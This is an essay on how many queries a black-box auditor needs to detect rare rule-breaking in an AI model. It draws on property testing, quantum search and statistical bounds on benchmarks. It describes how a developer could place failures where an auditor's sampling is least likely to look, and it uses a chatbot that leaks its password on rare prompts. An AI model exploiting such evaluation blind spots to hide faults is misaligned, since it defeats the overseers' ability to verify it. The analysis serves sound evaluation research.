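### Why no choice of queries avoids the cost

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that fails on one input in 1,000. An auditor who queries it at random needs 1,000 queries on average to find the first failure, and 2,996 to find one with 95% probability. Srivastava presents ln(1/δ)/ε as the number of queries that detection requires, but the derivation from (1 − ε)^k shows only that this many are enough. Proving that far fewer would not be enough requires a separate argument.

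Suppose the faulty model's failures are a random set containing a fraction ε of all inputs. Until the auditor finds a failure, every answer is 0, so an adaptive auditor again works through a fixed list of inputs. Each input on the list is a failure with probability ε, so k queries find at least one failure with probability at most kε. To find one with 95% probability, the auditor therefore needs at least 0.95/ε queries.

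This bound is about a third of the number in the table, because adding up the k probabilities counts some cases more than once. The exact calculation gives a number much closer to the table's. In a large domain, any k different inputs all miss the random set with probability very close to (1 − ε)^k. An auditor who never accuses a compliant model therefore cannot do noticeably better than 299 queries for a failure rate of 1%. An auditor willing to accuse 5% of compliant models at random could use 293.

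A fairly short program's failures can be as hard to find as those on a random list of inputs. In Srivastava's construction, the model computes a polynomial of the input with random coefficients, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and fails if the scaled value is below ε. The polynomial needs no more coefficients than the auditor has queries, which keeps the program short.

Fischer (2024) proves a more general result in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, without placing the failures at random. Any randomised method with k queries tries each input with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most k. A developer who knows the method, but not the auditor's random choices, can put the failures on the inputs that the auditor is least likely to try. The auditor then finds one with probability at most kε. To err at most a third of the time on either kind of model, the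 auditor therefore needs at least 1/(3ε) queries. Researchers had long assumed that every non-trivial property needs on the order of 1/ε queries, but Fischer knew of no earlier published proof that covered all of them.

An auditor who favours plausible prompts instead of sampling uniformly is less likely to catch failures on the other prompts, which may be acceptable if nobody will ever send them.

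### Property testing

Property testing is the general theory of promises with a gap. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, defines a tester by two requirements:

- If a function has the property, the tester accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If a function is far from having the property, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3. "Far" means that one would have to change more than a stated fraction of the function's values to give it the property.

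The 2/3 is arbitrary, because an auditor can make the error as small as desired by repeating the test and taking a majority vote. Either verdict counts as correct for functions that lack the property but are close to having it.

Only the function that is 0 everywhere has the property "never breaks the rule", so a function's distance from this property is its failure rate. The test with ln(1/δ)/ε queries always accepts a compliant model, so it has what Goldreich calls one-sided error.

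Goldreich lists several situations in which such an approximate decision is useful. In one, every object the tester will meet either has the property or is far from it, which is what the Deutsch–Jozsa problem promises. In another, objects close to having the property are good enough. That may be true of a chatbot that occasionally formats a table badly, but it is much less plausible for one that guards a password, because an attacker who finds the one prompt that works can reuse it and tell others. An approximate decision can also serve as a quick first check, so that only the models that pass go on to a slower exact check.

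Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* traces the theory to tests of whether programs compute certain algebraic functions correctly. These functions are too large to write out, but anyone can run the program on an input, as an auditor does with a black-box model.

### What the Deutsch–Jozsa test returns when its promise is false

With 21 random queries, the test for constant or balanced functions wrongly returns "constant" for a balanced function less than once in a million runs. The next table gives the probability that it returns "constant" at other failure rates.

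| True failure rate | Probability of "constant" with 21 queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 3.2% | about 50% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

If a model fails once in a million inputs, the auditor will therefore almost always wrongly conclude that it is constant. The guarantee of less than one error in a million does not apply, because it covers only functions that satisfy the promise. The auditor cannot detect the mistake from the answers, because a run of 21 zeros looks the same whether the model never fails or fails once in a million inputs.

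The verdict "balanced" would be just as false for this model, but the auditor could reach it only after finding a prompt on which the model fails. That prompt is evidence of a fault even if the promise is false, so the auditor should report it along with the verdict. The 21 zeros are also somewhat informative without the promise, because a model with a failure rate of 13.3% or more would produce them less than 5% of the time. Confidence bounds for real test sets use the same kind of reasoning.

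The share of functions that satisfy the promise shrinks quickly as n grows. It is 72 of 256 for three bits, and a formula in *The Deutsch-Jozsa Problem* (2009) gives 1.2% for 12 bits and about 7 × 10^(−16) for 100 bits. Most functions that break the promise are 1 on very nearly half of their inputs, so they are almost balanced. Functions with rare failures are a tiny minority of all functions, but training a model to follow a rule makes it more likely to be one of them.

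### Allowing for some failures

A model that fails very rarely may be acceptable, but a test that rejects at the first failure will reject it if the auditor makes enough queries. Brazier and Plenio studied this problem by changing some values of constant and balanced functions, so that a "constant" function may have some exceptions. They found that the classical test, which stops at the first difference, then becomes "particularly poor". If 1% of a nearly constant function's values are exceptions, the test wrongly returns "balanced" 19% of the time with 21 queries and 95% of the time with 300.

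Brazier and Plenio replaced it with a test that estimates the proportion of zeros from a sample. The test returns "balanced" if this proportion is between 25% and 75%, and "constant" otherwise. With 21 queries, it misclassifies the function with 1% exceptions about once in 20 million runs. However, the error rate on exactly balanced functions rises from less than one in a million to 2.7%. Fewer than 120 queries are enough to bring that rate back below one in a million.

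This is an example of tolerant testing, in which the tester must also accept functions that are close to having the property. For failure rates, the auditor chooses two limits, a and b, and must accept a model whose rate is at most a and reject one whose rate is at least b. Either verdict is allowed in between. The number of queries depends on both where the limits are and how far apart they are. In the following table, the limits are always one percentage point apart, and the auditor may err 5% of the time in either direction.

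| Accept up to a | Reject from b | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,600 |
| 49.5% | 50.5% | about 27,000 |

The difference comes from chance variation in the sample. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate in k random queries has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). This is zero for a model that never fails, so a single observed failure shows that p is not zero. The standard deviation is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(2√k), and halving it takes four times as many queries.

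The same calculation gives the number of queries needed to estimate a failure rate to within g. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2g²) random queries are always enough. For δ = 5%, that is about 18,400 queries for an estimate within one percentage point and 1.84 million for one within a tenth of a percentage point. When the rate is not near 0 or 1, no method can do much better. In k queries, a model with a failure rate of 1/2 + g gives about 2gk more failures than one with a rate of 1/2 − g. Chance alone moves the number of failures by about √k/2, so k must be at least of order 1/g² to tell the two models apart reliably.

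Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved lower bounds on the number of queries that general sampling methods need, and known methods match these bounds up to a constant factor. *Streaming Algorithms from Precision Sampling* (2010) gives a version for expected queries, which states that a method whose estimate is within g of the true average with probability 2/3 needs at least a constant times 1/g² expected queries on some function, provided the domain has more than 1/g⁴ inputs. In a small domain, the auditor may do better by querying every input.

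Deciding which side of a limit the failure rate is on takes far more queries when there is no gap around the limit. Goldreich's example is deciding whether more than half of the bits in a list are 1. A function on 4,096 inputs with 2,048 ones and another with 2,049 may differ on a single input. Goldreich proves that even a randomised, adaptive method must query at least a third of all inputs to decide this with an error probability of at most 1/3. If the tester may ignore rates within g below one half, the number of queries falls to order 1/g², whatever the size of the domain.

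For some other properties, tolerant testing needs many more queries than strict testing. Fischer and Fortnow, in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed a property that a strict tester can check with a number of queries independent of the input's length, while a tolerant tester needs a number that grows as a power of the length. Their inputs consist of many copies of a string that is hard to check and a short proof that makes checking easy. The proof is such a small part of the input that ruining it completely still leaves the input close to having the property. A tolerant tester has to accept that input, so it cannot rely on the proof. Limits on the failure rate do not have this problem, because they are symmetric properties. Goldreich shows that on the order of 1/g² queries are enough to distinguish functions that have such a property from those more than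 g away from it.

### When one failure implies many others

An auditor needs far fewer queries if a failure on one input implies failures on many others. This is true of linear functions, for which f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y. A linear f that is not 0 everywhere is 1 on exactly half of its inputs. An auditor who knows that the behaviour function is linear can therefore use five random queries to find out whether the model ever fails, with at most a 5% chance of error. The auditor can be certain after n queries, one for each input that contains a single 1, because these values determine all the others. For the three-bit chatbot, the prompts would be 001, 010 and 100.

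The standard linearity test picks random inputs x and y and checks whether f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y), which always holds for linear functions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that a function fails each check with probability at least its distance from the nearest linear function. If that distance is at least a quarter, 11 checks (33 queries) will find a violation with more than 95% probability, for any n. If the inputs were not related this way, even 90 random queries on 100-bit inputs would almost certainly fail to expose a nonlinear function, because some linear function would fit the answers.

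The linearity test works because each value must agree with many pairs of other values. If f is linear except for one wrong value, every triple containing that value fails the test. An auditor who already suspected that input could confirm the violation with three queries, but otherwise would have to find it by chance, and a random triple includes it with probability only about 3/2^n. With few queries, even this test can detect widespread violations but is unlikely to find a single exception.

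Other assumptions about structure reduce the number of queries by different amounts. Suppose a model's failures depend on at most j of the n input bits (such a function is called a j-junta). If the model ever fails, it then fails on at least 1 in 2^j inputs, because the other bits make no difference. With j = 10, about 3,070 random queries give a 5% error probability, even for prompts of 1,661 bits. If instead we assume that adding a feature to a prompt never turns a failure into a compliant answer, a single query on 111 would show whether the three-bit chatbot ever reveals its password.

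The auditor might hope to test such an assumption rather than trust it. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold*, reduced the number of queries needed to test whether a function is a j-junta to order j·2^j + 1/ε, where ε is the distance the tester must detect. Earlier methods needed order j log j + j/ε queries. Neither number depends on n, and for small ε the new one matches the known lower bound of order 1/ε.

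Because of that remaining 1/ε, rare failures still take many queries to detect. The function that is 0 everywhere is linear and depends on no input bits, so it passes both tests. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion differs from this function only on those prompts, so a tester needs about a billion queries to tell the two apart. The rule "never reveals the password" does not reduce that number, because it requires each answer to be 0 separately and does not relate the answers to one another. A model that reveals its password on one prompt may well do so on similar prompts, but an auditor who relies on this is assuming something about the model that a small number of queries cannot confirm.

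A tester can also use the structure of the machine that computes the function. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) gives a tester for whether a simple neural network outputs 0 on every input. The tester reads individual weights, so it needs white-box access. For some faulty networks, the number of weights it must read does not depend on the network's size, while testing random inputs would take exponentially many queries in n to find a failure. The tester still relies on a gap, now in the weights as well as the outputs. It is guaranteed to reject a network only if making it output 0 on almost all inputs would require changing more than a stated fraction of its weights, so it may accept a faulty network that a few changes would repair.

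## Could a single quantum query replace the audit?

The quantum solution to the Deutsch–Jozsa problem needs only one query, but it depends on the same promise as the classical tests. The query also requires a kind of access to the model that ordinary users do not have.

### Superposition, phase and interference

A quantum system can be in a superposition of several ordinary states, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the system yields only one of these states, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative, and its sign is the simplest case of phase. When several paths lead to the same result, their amplitudes add up, so paths with the same sign reinforce each other and paths with opposite signs cancel out, an effect called interference.

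Cleve and colleagues explain quantum algorithms with an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror sends a single photon along two paths at once, and a second mirror of the same kind brings the paths together in front of two detectors. If both paths leave the sign of the photon's amplitude unchanged, or both reverse it, the photon always arrives at detector 0. If only one path reverses the sign, the photon always arrives at detector 1. One photon therefore shows whether the two paths have the same setting, but not what either setting is. If the paths stand for the inputs 0 and 1, and a reversed sign means that f is 1 for that input, this is the constant-or-balanced problem for a single input bit.

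Superposition alone would not help an auditor. If the auditor ran the chatbot on a superposition of all prompts and then measured the result, they would get one random prompt with its answer, which an ordinary random query also gives (*Quantum Computing*). The algorithm has to make the answers interfere before the measurement.

### The circuit

The circuit uses n qubits (quantum bits), one for each input bit, and has four steps:

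1. Set all qubits to 0 and apply a Hadamard gate, which acts like the half-silvered mirror, to each. Every input now has the same amplitude, 1/√(2^n).
2. Make one query, which reverses the sign of the amplitude of every input x with f(x) = 1.
3. Apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit again. The all-zeros state now has an amplitude equal to the average of the 2^n signs.
4. Measure the qubits. Report "constant" if all of them are 0, and "balanced" otherwise.

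If f is constant, all the signs agree and their average is 1 or −1, so the measurement always gives all zeros. If f is balanced, half the signs are positive and half are negative, so their average is 0 and the measurement never gives all zeros.

An ordinary query returns f(x) instead of changing a sign. Its quantum form flips an extra qubit whenever f(x) = 1. The auditor can turn this flip into a sign change by preparing the extra qubit with a positive amplitude for 0 and a negative amplitude of the same size for 1. Flipping the qubit then swaps the two amplitudes, which multiplies both by −1. Johansson and Larsson, discussed below, call this phase kick-back.

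Deutsch and Jozsa's 1992 version wrote f(x) into an extra qubit, reversed the sign where that qubit held a 1, and then made a second query to erase the value, because a leftover record of f(x) would have kept inputs with different values from interfering with each other. Cleve and colleagues prepared the extra qubit in a way that leaves no record to erase, so one query is enough. They also improved Deutsch's 1985 method for a single input bit, which was inconclusive half the time.

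The next table follows the circuit for n = 2, using only the language and tone of the chatbot prompts. Each prompt starts with an amplitude of 1/2.

| Amplitude after the query | Never reveals the password | Reveals it in French | Reveals it only in blunt French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (English, polite) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 (English, blunt) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 (French, polite) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
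| 11 (French, blunt) | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Average of the four signs** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Probability of measuring 00** | 100% | 0% | 25% |

For the chatbot that fails in French, the measurement always gives 10, which identifies language as the feature that matters. Bernstein and Vazirani made this a separate problem in 1993. If f is linear, the same circuit uses one query to find every input bit that f depends on, whereas a classical auditor needs n queries.

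The chatbot in the last column breaks the promise because it is neither constant nor balanced. The circuit outputs "constant" a quarter of the time and "balanced" otherwise, so its answer is always wrong.

### What one quantum query shows without the promise

The same calculation works for any failure rate ε. A fraction 1 − ε of the signs are positive and a fraction ε are negative, so their average is 1 − 2ε. The probability of measuring all zeros is therefore (1 − 2ε)², and the probability of any other outcome is

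1 − (1 − 2ε)² = 4ε(1 − ε).

Any outcome other than all zeros proves that f is not constant. If the model fails on one prompt in a million, each run has only about a 4 in a million chance of producing such an outcome. A random classical query has a 1 in a million chance of finding a failure, so the quantum query is about four times as likely to expose the fault. To expose it with 95% probability, the auditor needs about 750,000 quantum runs or 3 million classical queries.

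The classical auditor's extra work produces a more useful result, a prompt on which the model fails. The string the quantum circuit returns is usually not such a prompt. If the model fails on a single input, every string other than all zeros is equally likely, wherever the failure is. The auditor would know that a fault exists but could not show the developer an example.

A cleverer measurement would not make a single run conclusive. In *A Generalization of Deutsch's Example*, Costantini and Smeraldi considered how to decide whether a function is constant when there is no promise. With more than two inputs, the quantum state that a constant function produces is a combination of states that non-constant functions produce. No measurement can therefore pick out the constant functions alone, so a run can show with certainty that a function is not constant, but can only show that it is probably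 constant.

Under some weaker promises, certainty is still possible with more queries. If the "constant" function may have up to e exceptions, Qiu and Zheng prove in *Characterizations of symmetrically partial Boolean functions with exact quantum query complexity* that e + 1 quantum queries are necessary and sufficient to avoid all error. For a function of three bits with up to one exception, this means two quantum queries instead of six classical ones, although a "constant" verdict still means only "nearly constant".

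A quantum auditor needs as many queries as a classical one to be certain that the model never breaks the rule. Qiu and Zheng cite a result that deciding without error whether at least t of N inputs give 1 takes the larger of t and N − t + 1 quantum queries. For t = 1 this equals N, so a quantum auditor without a promise must make 2^n queries, or eight for the three-bit chatbot.

If the auditor accepts some error, the weaker promise also reduces the quantum advantage. Brazier and Plenio compared a majority vote over repeated runs of the circuit with their classical sampling test. When both use the same large number of queries, the quantum vote makes fewer errors if less than about 9.7% of the function's values are exceptions. Above that percentage, the classical test makes fewer errors.

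### Searching for rare failures

In 1996, Lov Grover published a better quantum method for rare failures. For the chatbot that fails only in blunt French, the amplitudes after the query are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. Grover's method reflects each amplitude about this average, moving it to the same distance on the other side. The first three become 0 and the last becomes 1. A measurement then gives 11, the only failing prompt, with certainty after one query.

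With more inputs, the auditor has to repeat the query and the reflection. In *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000) generalised the method and calculated the number of rounds needed. Let θ be the angle whose sine is √ε, where ε is the failure rate. After m rounds, a measurement gives a failing input with probability sin²((2m + 1)θ). This is close to 1 when m is about π/(4θ), which for small ε is about 0.785/√ε. For a failure rate of one in a million, the auditor needs about 785 rounds with one quantum query each, then one ordinary query to confirm the failure.

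The square root appears because each round adds about 2√ε to the amplitude of the failing inputs, and the probability is the square of the amplitude. Each random classical query adds only about ε to the probability of success.

| Failure rate ε | Random classical queries | Runs of the Deutsch–Jozsa circuit | Rounds of amplitude amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 | 78 |
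| 1 in a million | 3 million | 750,000 | 785 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 750 million | 25,000 |
| One prompt among 10^500 | about 10^500 | 7 × 10^499 | 8 × 10^249 |

The first two methods in the table detect the fault with 95% probability, and amplitude amplification with more than 99%. The last column assumes that the auditor knows ε. Too many rounds are as bad as too few, because the amplitude of the failing inputs shrinks after its peak. At a failure rate of one in a million, that amplitude is almost back to zero after 1,570 rounds.

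If ε is unknown, the auditor can choose the number of rounds at random from a range that gradually grows. Brassard and colleagues show that this still takes on the order of 1/√ε queries on average, but that the search never ends if the model has no failures. The auditor therefore has to set a stopping point, and can then rule out only failure rates above a certain level, with a small error probability.

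According to *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* (2013), amplitude amplification also speeds up classical testers that always accept a function with the property being tested. A quantum linearity test, for example, needs on the order of 1/√ε queries. Brassard and colleagues use a related method to estimate a failure rate. About 320 rounds give an estimate within one percentage point with 81% probability. The median of seven such estimates is within that margin more than 95% of the time and takes about 2,200 queries in total, instead of 18,400.

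No quantum method can find a single failing input with substantially fewer queries than Grover's. If the same audit runs once on a model that never fails and once on a model that fails only on input i, the two runs differ only through the amplitude that each query places on i. In each query, the squared amplitudes of all N = 2^n inputs sum to 1, so the amplitude on a typical input is at most about 1/√N. Each query can therefore move the two quantum states apart by only about 2/√N. The audit can tell the models apart only if the states end up clearly different, which takes on the order of √N, or 2^(n/2), queries.

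For 40-bit inputs, about 820,000 quantum queries suffice, which would take 14 minutes at 1,000 a second. Random classical queries would take 33 years at the same speed. For 100-token prompts, even the quantum search would take more than 10^239 years at that speed.

### Faulty quantum queries

These counts assume that every query works. *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle* (Regev and Schiff, 2012) considers a black box that does nothing with some probability r on each query. In Grover's method, the query and the reflection together turn the quantum state a small step towards the failing input. When a query does nothing, the following steps turn the state in the opposite direction. The state then moves back and forth at random and needs on the order of N steps to reach the failing input.

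Regev and Schiff prove that no other quantum method avoids this, since any method that detects a single failing input with 90% probability needs more than rN/(10(1 − r)) queries. With 40-bit inputs and a fault in 1% of queries, that bound is about 1.1 billion queries, compared with 820,000 without faults.

The Deutsch–Jozsa circuit tolerates such faults much better. If the query does nothing, the circuit measures all zeros, so it misclassifies a balanced function with probability r. At r = 1%, three runs reduce the error probability to one in a million. However, the method loses its main advantage over random classical queries, which was that it made no errors.

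*Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (Lolck, Mančinska and Paraashar, 2024) shows that some quantum advantages survive this kind of fault. It converts any method with q queries into one that tolerates the faults and uses on the order of q³ log q queries. An advantage greater than roughly cubic therefore survives, but Grover's is only quadratic.

The type of noise also matters. *Noisy Quantum Learning Theory* (2025) reports that several other kinds of constant noise eliminate Grover's advantage, including noise that affects a single qubit before and after each query. But *Oracle Distillation* (Shen and Choi, 2026) proves that some of the advantage survives if errors strike each qubit independently after the query, at a rate below about 5 in 10,000. Its method queries the black box many times in a way that hides the intended input from the noise, then combines the weak responses into one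 reliable query. The method assumes the auditor's quantum computer works perfectly. Errors before the query are harder to handle, and the paper's extension to them requires an auditor who can interrupt a query partway through.

Regev and Schiff's limit applies only to a true black box. An auditor who has the circuit that computes f can protect it with standard error correction. Shen and Choi note that such correction requires knowing what the operation is supposed to be.

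### Can an auditor make a quantum query?

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts and returns ordinary text. A quantum computer does not help if the model accepts only classical queries. Agarwal, Rao and Song (2026), in *Noisy Quantum Query Complexity via Fractional Block Sensitivity*, studied methods that combine C classical queries with Q quantum ones. Detecting a single failing input among N requires C + Q² to be at least on the order of N. With an API, Q is zero, so the auditor still needs on the order of N classical queries. Even 1,000 quantum queries could replace only on the order of a million classical ones.

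In principle, a quantum computer could run the whole behaviour function f on a superposition of prompts, because reversible gates can carry out any classical computation. The circuit would have to include the judge as well as the model, since f depends on both. The judge would have to be a program, because a human cannot read a superposition of responses. The circuit would also have to fix any randomness in the model's outputs and erase all intermediate results, which would otherwise prevent interference.

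Even logging the prompts would remove the quantum speedup. Agarwal and colleagues analyse noise that records which input a query used. If this noise affects a constant fraction of the queries, the search again takes on the order of N queries. A service that logged every prompt would introduce this noise into every query.

Building the quantum circuit requires the model's weights, because the circuit has to carry out the calculations they define. An auditor who could build it would therefore have much more than black-box access. The developer could instead build it and let the auditor send qubits to it, but the auditor would then have to trust that the circuit computes the same function as the model in use. Comparing the two on sample prompts would be another black-box audit, and could easily miss rare differences.

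Current quantum hardware is far too small to run such a query. The August 2026 edition of *Quantum Computing* states that the most advanced quantum computers typically work with 100 to 200 qubits. A 100-token prompt would need about 1,661 qubits for the input alone, and the model's calculations and error correction would need more. Small experiments with error-corrected computation have behaved as the theory predicts, but the notes call scaling up to thousands or millions of qubits "an enormous task".

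### Is the comparison fair?

The one quantum query and the 2^(n-1)+1 classical queries are made to different black boxes. The classical box accepts one input at a time, while the quantum box accepts a superposition of inputs and can change the signs of its terms. Some researchers have asked what happens if the classical solver also gets a more powerful box.

Calude's *De-Quantising the Solution of Deutsch's Problem* solves the problem for a single input bit with one query and no quantum physics. The box acts on complex numbers, setting the sign of the real part according to f(0) and the sign of the imaginary part according to f(1). The solver enters 1 + i and multiplies the output by i − 1. The result is real if f is balanced and imaginary if f is constant.

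However, one query to Calude's box gives both values of f, because its four possible outputs, 1 − i, 1 + i, −1 − i and −1 + i, are all different, whereas a single quantum query shows only whether the two values are equal. Calude also concedes that his idea does not scale uniformly, because n qubits can represent 2^n states at once.

*Efficient Classical Simulation of the Deutsch-Jozsa and Simon's Algorithms* (Johansson and Larsson, 2015) describes a classical version of the algorithm that works for any n. It replaces each qubit with two classical bits, one for its value and one for its phase, and a Hadamard gate swaps the two. Any balanced function can be computed by rearranging the inputs and then reading off one bit. In the box for a balanced function, a controlled-NOT gate copies that bit to the output and flips the corresponding phase bit. A box for a constant function has no such gate,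 so the solver can tell the two kinds apart with one query, using twice as many bits as the quantum computer has qubits.

One objection is that this box gives the answer away, since its phase bit shows whether the gate is present. Johansson and Larsson reply that the quantum box also has to do more than compute f. They describe a quantum operation that returns the right value for every ordinary input but adds an extra sign wherever f is 1. The signs then cancel, and the Deutsch–Jozsa circuit always outputs "constant". In their view, both boxes must satisfy the same extra condition, phase kick-back, so the fair comparison is between the two boxes, not between either one and a plain classical function.

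The two boxes still differ in how someone can build them. A standard conversion turns any program for f into a suitable quantum circuit, even if nobody knows whether f is balanced. Johansson and Larsson's simulation, however, depends on how the program is written. Suppose the three-bit chatbot reveals its password whenever at least two of the three features are present. This function is balanced, and a circuit can compute it with three Toffoli gates, each checking one pair of features. In their simulation, Toffoli gates do not change the phase bits, so this circuit would return "constant". The quantum version of the same circuit gives the right answer.

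Johansson and Larsson make a good case that the single query works because the box is richer. They do not reduce the number of queries needed with an ordinary classical box, which is what an API provides. Their simulation also has no counterpart for Grover's search, so the dispute does not affect Grover's quadratic advantage in finding rare failures.

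## What does a clean sample of prompts certify?

Auditors often take their prompts from a published benchmark or from user logs. If an auditor tries k of these prompts and the model complies with the rule every time, the failure rate ε may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high, and the auditor can calculate an upper limit for it.

### The zero-failure bound

If the prompts are independent draws from some distribution, and ε is the failure rate under that distribution, all k answers are compliant with probability (1 − ε)^k. The auditor looks for the highest ε at which a clean sample would still have a probability of δ. Solving (1 − ε)^k = δ gives

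ε = 1 − δ^(1/k).

For δ = 5%, this is very close to 3/k, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean prompts k | Upper bound on ε at 95% confidence | 3/k |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 54 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% (1 in 701) | 0.143% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | 0.003% |

A clean sample of 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's failure rate, with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the method, meaning that if a model's failure rate is above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples of that size will be clean. A single failure among the 520 prompts raises the bound to 0.91%.

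For a chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day, a bound of 0.57% still allows about 574,000 failures a day.

The first two rows of the table come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation protocol that treats safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count". In a test of how often the evaluator lets through a false signal, none of 20 components produced one. The paper reports this as a rate of at most 13.9%, below its preset tolerance of 20%, and makes no claim about kinds of component outside the test.

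Nobody drew a benchmark's prompts at random from all possible prompts, so to apply the bound, the auditor also has to assume that they are a random sample of some larger population of similar prompts. User logs come from a real population, the prompts people sent in a certain period.

### Which failure rates a benchmark can certify

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's beliefs. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company. Most of the argument is arithmetic that a reader can repeat.

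Suppose the failure rate is either ε or half of ε. A clean sample of k prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2)]^k, which is about e^(−kε/2). With 520 prompts, the odds fall by a factor of almost 14 if ε = 1%, but only 1.3 if ε = 0.1%.

To reduce the odds by a factor F, the auditor therefore needs a failure rate of at least about

ε = 2 ln(F)/k.

This is Kaur's boundary between the rates that a benchmark of a given size can certify and those it cannot. In the general formula, 1/(1 − r) replaces the 2, where r is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one. If auditors can run at most 100,000 prompts and the lower rate is half the higher one, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

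| Higher failure rate ε | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds have to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing the riskier model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100.

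Kaur checked whether eight published test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, meet such requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to give a model with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None is large enough to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time, and the largest suite 12% of the time.

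Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the second fails less often. With the eight suites, that chance is between 15% and 59%.

These calculations take only the number of prompts from each suite, and Kaur assumed the failure rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often. The review therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect, not how safe any model is.

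Kaur also finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the failure rate ε is above a threshold, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. At ε = 0.2%, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, while one failure raises them by a factor of 1.2.

This finding is easy to misread at higher failure rates. In Kaur's main example, ε is 1%, and Kaur says a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. But in 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, and one with half that rate between two and three times. A single failure is below both averages, so it favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, while a clean result favours it by about 14 to 1. The figure of 1.4 is the ratio of the logarithms of 14 and 7, and both results are evidence for the safer model. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against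 the model only if ε is below about 0.27%.

The comparison is also between two rates above zero. A single failure still refutes the claim that a chatbot never reveals its password.

### Near-duplicate prompts

All these numbers assume independent prompts. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that complies with one member of a family is likely to comply with the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by replacing k with an effective sample size,

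k/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. The correlation is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose an auditor has 520 clean answers from 52 different requests for the password, each in ten paraphrases. The third column of the next table shows the zero-failure bound calculated with the effective sample size. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the families directly. The last column shows the result from a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate.

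| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The auditor cannot tell from a clean sample which row applies, because the answers do not vary within or between families. The auditor has to assume a value of ρ or estimate it from another model that fails more often on the same prompts.

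Questions in real benchmarks can be very highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions within a rule averages 0.9 across 30 models, so roughly 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

Even a tiny correlation matters in large families. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between models of similar rank on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, enough to reduce the effective sample size by almost half. For one pair of models, the effective sample size fell more than thirtyfold.

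Repeated answers to one prompt form a family too. Kaur cites a 2023 document in which Anthropic reported harmful responses from its model Claude 2 on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. The share of responses that are harmful is closer to what users experience, but a reader can estimate only the share of prompts that produce a harmful response.

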